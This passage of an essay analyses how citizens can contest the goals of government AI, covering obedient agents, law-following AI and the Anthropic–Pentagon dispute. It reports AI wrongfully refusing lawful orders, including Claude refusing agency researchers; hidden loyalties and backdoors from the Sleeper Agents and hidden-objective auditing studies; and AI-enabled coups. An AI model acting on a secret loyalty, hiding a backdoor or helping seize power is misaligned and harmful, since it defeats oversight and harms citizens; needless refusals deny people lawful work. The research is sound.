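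The method is a weak way to contest goals because it selects what people agree on. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse, so the public's rules included neither ranking. If a minister asked claimants and taxpayers to rank accuracy against savings, the resulting rules would probably leave out that ranking too. They would require the office to be fair, and the minister would still decide what that meant.

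In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI rewrote some passages and rejected or postponed other changes. It published the new wording but not a measurement of any change in a model.

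In both exercises, the company chose the questions and decided what to adopt. A government could bind its AI suppliers to public rules by writing the rules into their contracts, but claimants would still depend on the government to enforce those contracts.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people work out a common position on a goal. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose one draft, then produces a revised statement after members criticise the draft in writing.

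The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the mediators weren't professionals. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and another trial with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population had similar results. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticism as well as the majority's view.

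These results concern opinions after a short exercise, and no government had to act on them. The researchers acknowledged that the system doesn't check facts. It also works on whatever question the organiser sets. If the minister asks how the office should verify payslips, the machine may produce a statement that everyone can accept, even though nobody has discussed whether recovering money should be the priority.

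People also have to be willing to take part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by people, and expected it to be worse. A government that used AI to hear from more citizens might therefore change which citizens take part.

In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets people search AI legislation, ask questions about a bill and draft changes. In a study where 24 people worked with two bills that were new to them, most proposed changes were about how provisions would apply and who would enforce them, which are useful questions to put to a legislator. However, participants rarely opened the cited passages to check the AI's answers, so a misreading could end up in their proposals.

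### Voting on the goal directly

A referendum lets voters change a goal without waiting for their representatives. The result often binds the government, but someone has to write the question and get it onto the ballot. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance against facial recognition, won by a coalition of civil-rights groups, also required city departments to get legislators' approval before using other surveillance technology. In March 2024 voters weakened that protection by passing Proposition E, which the mayor had put on the ballot. It let the police try new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval.

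Voters also can't settle thousands of technical choices one at a time. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the American economist Robin Hanson proposed a system he called futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and betting markets would be used to choose the policies expected to raise it.

Suppose the legislature gives the benefit office an index that combines the share of eligible claimants paid on time with the share of payments that are correct. The office is considering a stricter fraud check, which would delay some payments and prevent some errors.

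| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants paid on time | 90% | 84% |
| Payments that are correct | 92% | 97% |
| Index if both parts count equally | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Index if payment on time counts 40% and correctness 60% | 91.2 | 91.8 |

Nobody knows these results in advance, so the office opens two markets. In the first, people trade a contract that will pay $1 for each point of next year's index if the office adopts the check. In the second, they trade a contract that will pay the same amount if the office rejects it. With equal weights, well-informed traders would price the first contract at about $90.50 and the second at about $91, so the office would reject the check. It would cancel the trades in the first market and return the money. Trades in the second would stand, and people who had predicted the index well would profit.

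With weights of 40% and 60%, the same facts lead the office to adopt the check. The decision changes when on-time payment has a weight of about 45%. The markets have no influence over the weights, so the legislature would still have to argue about them. The index is also a proxy that leaves out families who give up on applying, so the markets could favour a policy that drives such families away.

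Hanson answers that elected representatives can amend the measure when it goes wrong, and that a flawed public measure is better than the unstated ones officials use now. This reply is fair where people can agree on what to count. It helps the cleaner less, because she would have to persuade a legislature to change the index, much as she already has to persuade it to change the act.

Traders can also manipulate market prices to mislead the office. A company that stood to earn $5 million from the stricter check could afford to lose $1 million pushing up the price of the first contract. Defenders of the markets reply that other traders could easily profit by betting against the company. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders who were paid to distort prices did not make the market less accurate. But Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found in 2013 that well-funded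 manipulators could mislead people who relied on the prices. The risk is probably greatest for small programmes that attract few traders.

Following an accurate price can also lead to a bad decision. If traders think the office will adopt the check only during a wave of fraud, they will expect a low index after adoption because of the fraud, even if the check helps. The office could reduce this problem by following the prices strictly, or by making a few decisions by lottery, but a minister would find it hard to defend a lottery over people's incomes.

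The main users of such markets have been cryptocurrency projects. MetaDAO, an online organisation, has used them since late 2023 to decide on proposals, with the price of its own token as the measure. In 2025 Optimism, another cryptocurrency project, let traders choose which software projects should receive grants by betting play money on how much money each would attract. By Optimism's account, the winners did better on that measure than a committee's choices, but traders had predicted several times more growth than occurred. Unlike a benefit office, these organisations have a single measure that most of their members accept.

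### Buterin's steering wheel

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025) that people have too little time to vote on everything, and that handing all decisions to one AI system would be dangerous, partly because people would learn how to trick it. He proposed instead that many AI systems compete under simple rules while people provide a small amount of careful judgement. The first application was to divide credit among the many pieces of software that Ethereum depends on. Human jurors compare a few pairs of these pieces, AI systems propose values for the whole set, and the systems that best match the jurors' answers have the most influence.

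In the benefit office, a jury of claimants, taxpayers and caseworkers might decide 500 difficult cases. Several suppliers' systems would decide the same cases without seeing the jury's answers, and the office would use the system that agreed with the jury most often. If the jury kept paying people who were still looking for missing payslips, the winning system would too. The jury would influence how goals are ranked without having to write out a ranking, which may suit people who find cases easier to judge than principles.

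But 500 cases can miss rare situations. A situation found in one claim in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing among them, and the winning system might handle it in a way the jury would reject. Someone independent would also need to pick the jurors and the cases, because whoever picks them can influence the result. And if the office asks the jury only whether to stop each payment, the jury can't tell it to look for families it has underpaid.

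### Comparing the routes

The table rates each route against the six conditions for a real challenge and includes two legal routes for comparison. The ratings are rough judgements of how the routes usually work.

| Route | Does the result bind? | Notice | Standing | Usable reasons | Forum able to change the goal | Protection meanwhile | Answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | Yes, for one case | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Varies | Often |
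| Suit over a statute's purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Act with an expiry date | Yes | Yes | Through a legislator | Yes | Yes | No | When it expires |
| Public register | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Impact assessment | Rarely | Varies | No | Varies | Partly | No | Yes, before launch |
| National audit office | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
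| Client council (Amsterdam) | No | Yes | Members only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public input to model rules | No | Partly | By invitation | Partly | No | No | Varies |
| AI-supported deliberation | No | Yes | By invitation | Yes | No | No | Varies |
| Referendum | Often | Yes | With enough support | Partly | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Futarchy | If the law says so | Yes | Anyone who can trade | Partly | No | No | Yes |
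| Jury steering AI systems | If the law says so | Partly | Jurors only | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Only legislatures and referendums have full power over a system's goal, but small groups have trouble reaching them, and the bodies that do listen to small groups mostly can't change the goal. A legislature could address this by letting a client council force a vote on a system's purpose before launch, and by suspending the system until the vote. Under such a rule, Amsterdam's elected councillors would have had to decide on Smart Check in March 2022, a year before they learned that it existed. They might have approved it, but they would have had to defend their reasons to the people on welfare, and the city might have saved much of the money it spent on the pilot.

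The power to force a vote would need limits. A client council that could suspend any system might also block one that paid people faster, so the legislature could set a deadline of, say, 60 days, after which the office could go ahead. It would also be important to select the members independently, because a minister who appoints the council can avoid a vote by choosing people who won't ask for one.

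## When obedient systems replace officials

A vote in the legislature helps the cleaner only if the benefit office obeys it. In the old office, the minister needed several hundred people to carry out an unlawful order. If she told them to stop paying a group that the act protected, some might refuse, somebody might call a journalist, and the rest might work slowly enough for a court to step in. Replacing them with obedient AI agents removes these obstacles without changing her legal powers.

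When obedient systems replace officials, one person or a small group can direct the whole government. Heads of government have often had the legal authority to do this but not the practical means. Automation can give them the means without a vote in the legislature, because on paper it only changes how an office processes files.

### A president's preferences in every file

In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) uses this prediction to argue that the real limits on American presidents have been practical rather than constitutional. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who may misread an instruction, delay it or never hear of it. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks AI could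 remove that limit within a few years.

He describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four of them extend what a president can do:

- Constant AI-driven security threats could justify permanent emergency powers.
- Automated detection could let the government punish every violation of every rule, though Congress set many penalties expecting prosecutors to pursue only serious cases.
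- Messages tailored to each citizen could drown out criticism.
- Military secrecy could hide AI systems that even their designers can't fully explain.

The fifth concerns control over the officials who use these powers. Under the "unitary executive" theory, the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this theory in cases about which officials a president may dismiss. But a president can dismiss only officials whose disobedience comes to light. Rozenshtein imagines a more thorough method that uses an AI model he calls "TrumpGPT", though any president could have one. The method would work in four steps.

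1. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts.
2. Agencies run every memo, agenda and recommendation through the model to check that it fits the president's priorities.
3. The model also predicts the president's view on matters the president has never considered, such as a rule on wetlands permits, by comparing them with known positions on energy.
4. Staff regularly show the president a sample of these decisions and use the answers to correct the model.

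In a benefit office, a supervisor who wanted to give a claimant another week to find a payslip would first have to consult an AI model that predicts what the minister would want. The minister may never have thought about late payslips, so the model would extrapolate from her speeches about fraud. Its answer would have her authority even though she hadn't made the decision, and she could later disown it.

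In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about the idea. He doubted that a model could capture the wishes of a president who keeps changing his mind, or that the US government was competent to build such a system in three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it wouldn't happen on the scale of his thought experiment, but replied that the model only needs to follow the president's wishes more faithfully than the present chain of subordinates does, and that even a 10% more powerful president would matter. He expects the method to work best for routine decisions about individuals. For example, if a model scored asylum applications, one administration could set it to refuse everyone and the next could set it to accept everyone.

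In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects presidents to consult a single model that draws on data from across the government. DiNapoli sees more danger in information flowing up to the president than in the president's preferences flowing down. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president doesn't legally have to follow.

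Either system could also shift power from the president to the people who choose the training speeches, select the sample or decide which data reach the model. These people could gain the influence that Niu found among secretaries at the Ming court. A few people would still direct the government, but voters wouldn't know their names.

### What the government has reportedly done

Most of Rozenshtein's argument is prediction, and his main example of something already done is weaker than his lecture suggests. He says the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to a January 2025 email offering them deferred resignation, then used AI to judge whether the work they listed in answer to a later email was "mission critical". In his conversation with Goldsmith, he said he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

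NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* reported at the time that three sources expected an AI system to assess the replies to the second email. Several agencies, including the FBI and the State Department, told staff not to answer, and the government's personnel office said replies were voluntary.

Fortune (2025) relayed a Reuters report in which two unnamed people alleged that DOGE was using AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment in employees' communications. DOGE didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Tech Policy Press describes reports that the Army used a tool called CamoGPT to search its records for references to diversity programmes. The Army confirmed that it used the tool but didn't explain how.

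These reports, together with the tools that the Administration for Children and Families uses to find grants that conflict with the president's orders, suggest that political screening by AI has begun. But the tools look for things the president has already condemned. None of the reports describes a model that predicts his view on a new question, or one that officials must consult before they act.

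### Four checks that depend on people

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) identifies four checks on the executive that could weaken if AI agents replace staff and nobody designs a substitute.

Replacing officials with obedient AI agents can remove one safeguard, which is that officials can refuse unlawful orders. American law protects civil servants who refuse to break the law, and those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. An AI agent has no job to lose and can't be sent to prison. Suppose an unlawful order needs 200 caseworkers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200). If five engineers, each with the same 2% chance of refusing, can carry out the order by editing the agents' instructions, the chance falls to about 10%. People influence one another,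 so their refusals aren't independent, and a single refusal may not stop the order, but a leader who needs fewer people still faces fewer who might refuse.

Human insiders can also expose what a government hides, as they did when they revealed the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Developers will have to build government AI agents to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to give their most controversial work to AI.

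Courts also need time to intervene. If 400 caseworkers each stop ten payments a day, cutting off 40,000 families takes ten working days. A judge who intervenes after three days protects 28,000 of them. AI agents might finish within an hour, and the families would then have to seek a remedy for harm already done. That is harder to get, especially from the federal government.

The last check is being able to trace an action to a known official. AI agents can act online, for example by hacking a political rival, without revealing that they work for the government. Actions can also be hard to trace inside an agency. DOGE used an AI script at the Department of Veterans Affairs to pick out contracts for possible cancellation, and many people in the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The script's author said he passed the list to others and that no contract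 ended "without human review". Both accounts may be true, but human review doesn't help a contractor who can't find out who the reviewer was.

### Systems loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme consequence, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power illegally have always needed others to cooperate. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their coup collapsed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the parliament. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems might not need anyone else's cooperation.

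The report describes three dangers. A head of government could openly replace staff with systems that put that person's orders above the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on if developers used it to build its successors. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

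Automated agents are more dangerous when they are loyal to a person than when they obey whoever holds an office. If a benefit office's agents obey the minister by name, she will still control the payments after voters or a court have removed her, whereas agents that obey whoever is minister will follow her successor from the first day.

No such coup has happened, and automating an army is far harder than automating benefit claims. But some experimental evidence supports the idea of hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist through safety training, but not that any government system has it.

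### The case for obedience

The main objection to these warnings, as Goldsmith put it, is that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. When a caseworker quietly delays a policy she dislikes, claimants can't contest that either, because she gives them no notice or reasons.

Resistance from officials also protects bad practices. Before 1965, local registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens off the electoral rolls. Congress overcame their resistance by suspending the tests and allowing federal examiners to register voters. Similarly, if 200 caseworkers each have a 2% chance of obstructing a lawful increase in the earnings limit, the minister will almost certainly meet some obstruction, even if the increase has wide public support.

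Obedient agents could make the head of an office easier to hold to account. When a policy fails in an office staffed by people, she can blame the staff and they can blame her instructions. If agents do exactly what she says, she is responsible for the failure. The Supreme Court has defended presidential control on the related ground that only the president and vice-president are elected by the whole nation. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about bureaucratic friction and that letting a president carry out an agenda has significant benefits.

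Rozenshtein replies that people should imagine the same power in the hands of a president they oppose. He also suggests that a balance between the president, Congress and the bureaucracy may express the public's will better than one person can. The first point shouldn't trouble someone who would accept an opponent's lawful policies after losing an election. The second is stronger when an order breaks a statute, because elected legislators wrote the statute. An official who refuses such an order is defending a democratic decision against an elected officeholder. An official who simply dislikes the policy can't justify refusing on those grounds.

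The objection therefore defeats some kinds of friction and leaves others standing.

| What an official does | Does it survive the objection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an order that clearly breaks an act or court order | Yes | It protects a decision by the legislature or a court |
| Argues against a policy on the record, then carries it out | Yes | The minister still decides |
| Reports suspected illegality to an auditor or legislative committee | Yes | An independent body can judge the claim |
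| Holds a drastic and irreversible action for a short, fixed time | Yes | A court gets a chance to act |
| Leaks a lawful but embarrassing plan | Sometimes | Voters learn of it, but the leaker chooses what they see |
| Quietly delays a lawful policy | No | Nobody can see or contest the delay |

### Building an agent that refuses

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues propose a machine equivalent of the lawful refusal. Law-following AI would serve its principal but refuse to act unlawfully, even when the principal orders it to. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which would break the law to serve its principal. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as persons with rights.

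A benefit office could build such agents in layers. For rules that software can check, the payment system could enforce the law by blocking any suspension of benefits unless the claimant has received notice. For less definite rules, developers could train the agents on examples, rewarding them for carrying out lawful orders and refusing unlawful ones. Before taking an unusual action, an agent could look up the relevant legislation and court judgments. A separate system could then review the plan and send doubtful cases to a lawyer.

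Testers would give the agents simulated orders, some blatantly unlawful and others disguised to look lawful. They would also have to test the whole office. One agent might list claimants from an ethnic minority, another might copy the list into a file, and a third might stop payments to everyone in that file. Only someone who saw all three steps would recognise the discrimination.

Finding a hidden loyalty requires deeper access to a model than customers usually have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A ministry that rents a model from a supplier usually has the same limited access as the fourth team.

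Wrongful refusals are a serious problem too. Suppose 100 of 100,000 instructions are unlawful, and the agents refuse 95% of those and 2% of the lawful ones. They stop 95 unlawful instructions and carry out five, but they refuse 1,998 lawful ones, so about 95% of their refusals are mistakes. A refusal should therefore pause the action and send it to a person outside the minister's control, rather than end the policy.

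Rozenshtein thinks nobody has yet worked out how to train a model to understand what "following the law" means. Solving that problem would not stop the system he fears most. He argues that most of what he describes fits within existing constitutional doctrine, so a law-abiding agent could still check every memo against the president's wishes.

### When lawyers disagree

A law-following agent has to rely on someone's interpretation of the law, and the obvious choice is the government's own. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives opinions that the rest of the executive normally treats as binding. In 2002 the office issued an opinion that defined torture very narrowly, and an agent that followed the office would have accepted that definition until a new head withdrew the opinion two years later. A president who appoints the lawyers could therefore stop an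 agent from refusing an order by getting a favourable opinion.

If the agent relied on its own reading of the law instead, its developer's training would influence what the law meant in practice. The agent could try to predict how a court would rule, but predictions are least reliable on new questions, and many disputes about executive power never reach a judge.

Robodebt shows how much depends on which legal sources an agent relies on. An agent that followed the later, more favourable legal advice might have continued raising debts until the Solicitor-General's opinion in 2019. One that gave more weight to the tribunal decisions against averaging could have stopped earlier, although those decisions settled only individual cases.

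A workable rule would have agents obey court orders and unambiguous statutes at once. If qualified lawyers disagreed about the law and the action would be hard to reverse, the agents would wait a few days while an outside body considered the question. American federal courts don't give advisory opinions, so Congress would have to let affected people sue before the action took effect or create another body to decide. Courts also haven't settled how far Congress may control the design of AI that the president uses.

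Replacing officials with obedient systems removes other checks besides refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether agents could comply automatically with court orders, send congressional committees real-time updates or report abuses to Congress themselves. Reporting would help replace leaks, though an agent with a high rate of false alarms would soon overwhelm a committee. The benefit office could restore time for challenges by delaying any instruction that stops more than 1,000 payments. It could keep people answerable for the agents' instructions by requiring a named official to digitally sign every change, with a copy held by the national auditor. These measures would also slow a lawful mass correction, so the delay would need an emergency exception that someone outside the office could review.

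### A company's constitution

Some limits on government AI come from the companies that build it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and conduct it trains its Claude models towards. Under it, Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required, and refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether it remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether they use it openly. The constitution forbids Claude, without exception, from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

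The document does more to restore the ability to refuse a task than the ability to expose wrongdoing. It lets Claude decline a task openly but, for now, all but rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough. The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Training also may not produce the conduct the document describes.

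The test for legitimacy goes further than law-following AI, because a lawful act can still help someone escape accountability. This makes the test more useful against the lawful concentration of power that Rozenshtein describes. But it also gives a company's model more discretion on questions that citizens dispute.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a developer can keep limits that a government rejects. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses"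 instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, should decide.

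Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to two court cases.

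On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The statute at issue concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. According to her order, the two restrictions were contract terms that the company couldn't enforce technically, and it couldn't see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

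On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government under the other statute, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but looked at "what Anthropic does, not why". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the judges relied partly on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

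Both rulings stood in the autumn. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that a permanent injunction blocks the broader measures challenged in California, but the department may still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of vital military AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

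The appeals court's reasoning could also affect law-following AI. A supplier would train such a system to refuse some orders, and the government might insist that those orders were lawful. A department could then argue that the refusals made the supplier a risk. The ruling didn't decide that question, but it gives suppliers a reason to hesitate before building such systems on their own initiative.

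### What the government demands when it buys

The government can also use contracts to shape how models behave. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, proposed a similar requirement for civilian contracts. An article in Lawfare called the agency's draft clause "governance by sledgehammer" but accepted that it addressed a real problem.

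Other rules concern what models say. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. That December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into contracts. Under the order, suppliers can show neutrality by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions, which could help outsiders see the model's goals. But the executive decides what counts as neutral, and a later president could define it differently.

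"Any lawful use" and law-following AI both let the government do whatever the law allows, but law-following AI also refuses unlawful orders. A contract could require models to accept every lawful use and refuse every unlawful one, with independent testers and an outside body to settle disputes. That would answer Hegseth's complaint about a company's veto without leaving the department to judge whether its own orders are lawful.

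### A director nobody elected

Anthropic's two restrictions favoured civil liberties, but a different company could use the same power to protect its profits or a political ally. Citizens can't vote out its chief executive, and they usually can't sue over a model's training unless it has harmed them in a way the law recognises. The company answers to its owners and customers, and in Anthropic's case the most important customer wanted the restrictions removed.

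| Limit on government AI | Who sets it | Who can remove it | How citizens can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Legislature, or a court if it is unconstitutional | Elections, lobbying and sometimes lawsuits |
| Procurement rule | Executive | Executive or legislature | Mainly elections |
| Contract term | Company and agency | Both together, or either by ending the contract | Rarely, because they may never see it |
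| Model training | Company | Company, or the agency by changing supplier | Public pressure on the company |

A company's limits also restrain the state only while its model is hard to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. If one supplier refuses and the next agrees, the refusal delays the government somewhat and perhaps leaves it with a worse model. The refusal may alert the public, as this dispute did, but it can't prevent the use the company objected to.

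It would be better to set such limits in law. A legislature could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens, or require a named person to make the decision before a weapon kills. But a president's party may control the legislature, and a president can veto a bill, so a company's refusal may be the only limit for some years. During that time, the company should apply the same rules to every government and publish what it trains its models to refuse, so that people can at least argue about it.

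In the benefit office, the act could forbid the agents to stop any payment without notice and bar both the minister and the supplier from removing that rule. The supplier would have to disclose every other refusal it had trained into the agents, and a legislative committee could order it to remove any that blocked a lawful policy. The minister could still raise or lower the earnings limit in an afternoon, but would need the legislature's consent to cut off a protected group.

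## Whether uncontestable direction makes institutions stable

Needing the legislature's consent slows the minister down, and a government that values stability may see this as a defect. If nobody could contest the benefit office's goals, the minister could plan ten years ahead, suppliers would know what to build, and no lawsuit or petition would stop a system halfway through its launch. A government could use this argument to justify removing every way to challenge those goals. The strength of the argument depends on what the government wants to keep stable.

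### Three meanings of stability

"Stability" can mean that a ruler stays in office. It can also mean that a regime survives, so that the same basic rules decide who governs even when the people in charge change. Or it can mean that institutions last and keep working, which they can do only if they find and correct their mistakes.

A country can have a secure ruler, a lasting regime or a reliable way to correct mistakes without having the others. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader, but the Soviet regime lasted another 27 years. In China, both the ruler and the regime survived a catastrophic failure to correct mistakes. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state based its share of the grain on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao Zedong led the party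 until he died in 1976, and the party still governs. On a much smaller scale, a minister could keep her post for 20 years while her AI agents underpaid the same families every month.

Rulers whom nobody can openly challenge still lose power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how authoritarian leaders fell between 1946 and 2008. The table covers the 303 who lost power unconstitutionally, so it leaves out those who died naturally or retired under the rules.

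| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The main danger to rulers came from people who worked with them. The count includes only leaders who fell, so it doesn't show that authoritarian leaders are less secure than elected ones. Elected leaders often lose office, but the rules provide for it and the regime continues. The count also ends long before governments had AI agents. A ruler who replaces officials and soldiers with obedient AI systems has fewer colleagues who could plot a coup, though each of the few engineers able to redirect those systems might be more dangerous than a general used to be.

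### Why losers accept defeat

The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that a party that loses an election usually obeys the winner because it expects a reasonable chance of winning later, and values that chance more than an attempt to seize power now. On this account, democracy can last even if nobody values it for its own sake, as long as the losers believe their defeat is temporary.

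The same reasoning applies to a single goal. A claimants' movement that fails to persuade the legislature to prioritize accurate payments over savings can try again after the next election. If the government has fixed savings as the higher priority so that no vote or court can change it, elections may continue, but they no longer give the movement a reason to be patient.

But losers also keep quiet for reasons other than the hope of winning. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina's in 1975. One explanation is that people in rich countries have more to lose from a violent conflict and less to gain from winning it. A peaceful rich country may therefore contain many people who have given up on changing the government's goals.

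### Rulers who can't learn what people think

Fear also distorts what a ruler hears. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a dictator has over people, the less he can trust their praise, because loyal subjects and secret enemies have the same reason to flatter him. He doesn't know how much support he has, so he spends heavily on rewarding his supporters and watching everyone else.

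In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott argued that governments simplify the people and land they govern so that officials can count, tax and manage them. One of his examples is Tanzania, whose government moved millions of rural people into planned villages in the 1970s, often away from fields they knew how to farm. The planners didn't have to listen to the villagers, who knew about soil and rainfall. Scott thought schemes like this did the most damage when an authoritarian state imposed them on a society too weak to resist. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that machine-learning algorithms now serve similar functions to the bureaucratic tools Scott described.

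Bad information can also make a ruler more repressive. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power later worse for him. He then chooses advisers for loyalty instead of competence, so even a calculating ruler can end up in an information bubble, and the weaker advice makes a serious mistake more likely.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that AI would probably make it harder for autocrats to learn what their subjects want, although many commentators have expected it to provide that information without elections or a free press. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic will falsify it, and a model trained on false statistics reproduces them. A biased system can also create its own evidence. If the police patrol one district because a model predicts crime there, they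 will record more crime there, which will make the next prediction look well founded. Residents of a democracy can notice the pattern and protest with some chance of success, but a ruler who punishes complaints loses that way of correcting the error.

Farrell (2023) admitted in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that these were "plausibility claims" and pointed to a test of a similar idea by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. When people censor themselves, the model has few examples of dangerous speech to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

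His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), states that the model became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, and even less accurate in a crisis, when people started to say what they really thought. According to Farrell, more data from censored sites barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, which the state couldn't censor, improved the model considerably. Imported data also has limits, because people inside China use coded phrases on Weibo and WeChat that may not resemble anything on Western platforms, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out.

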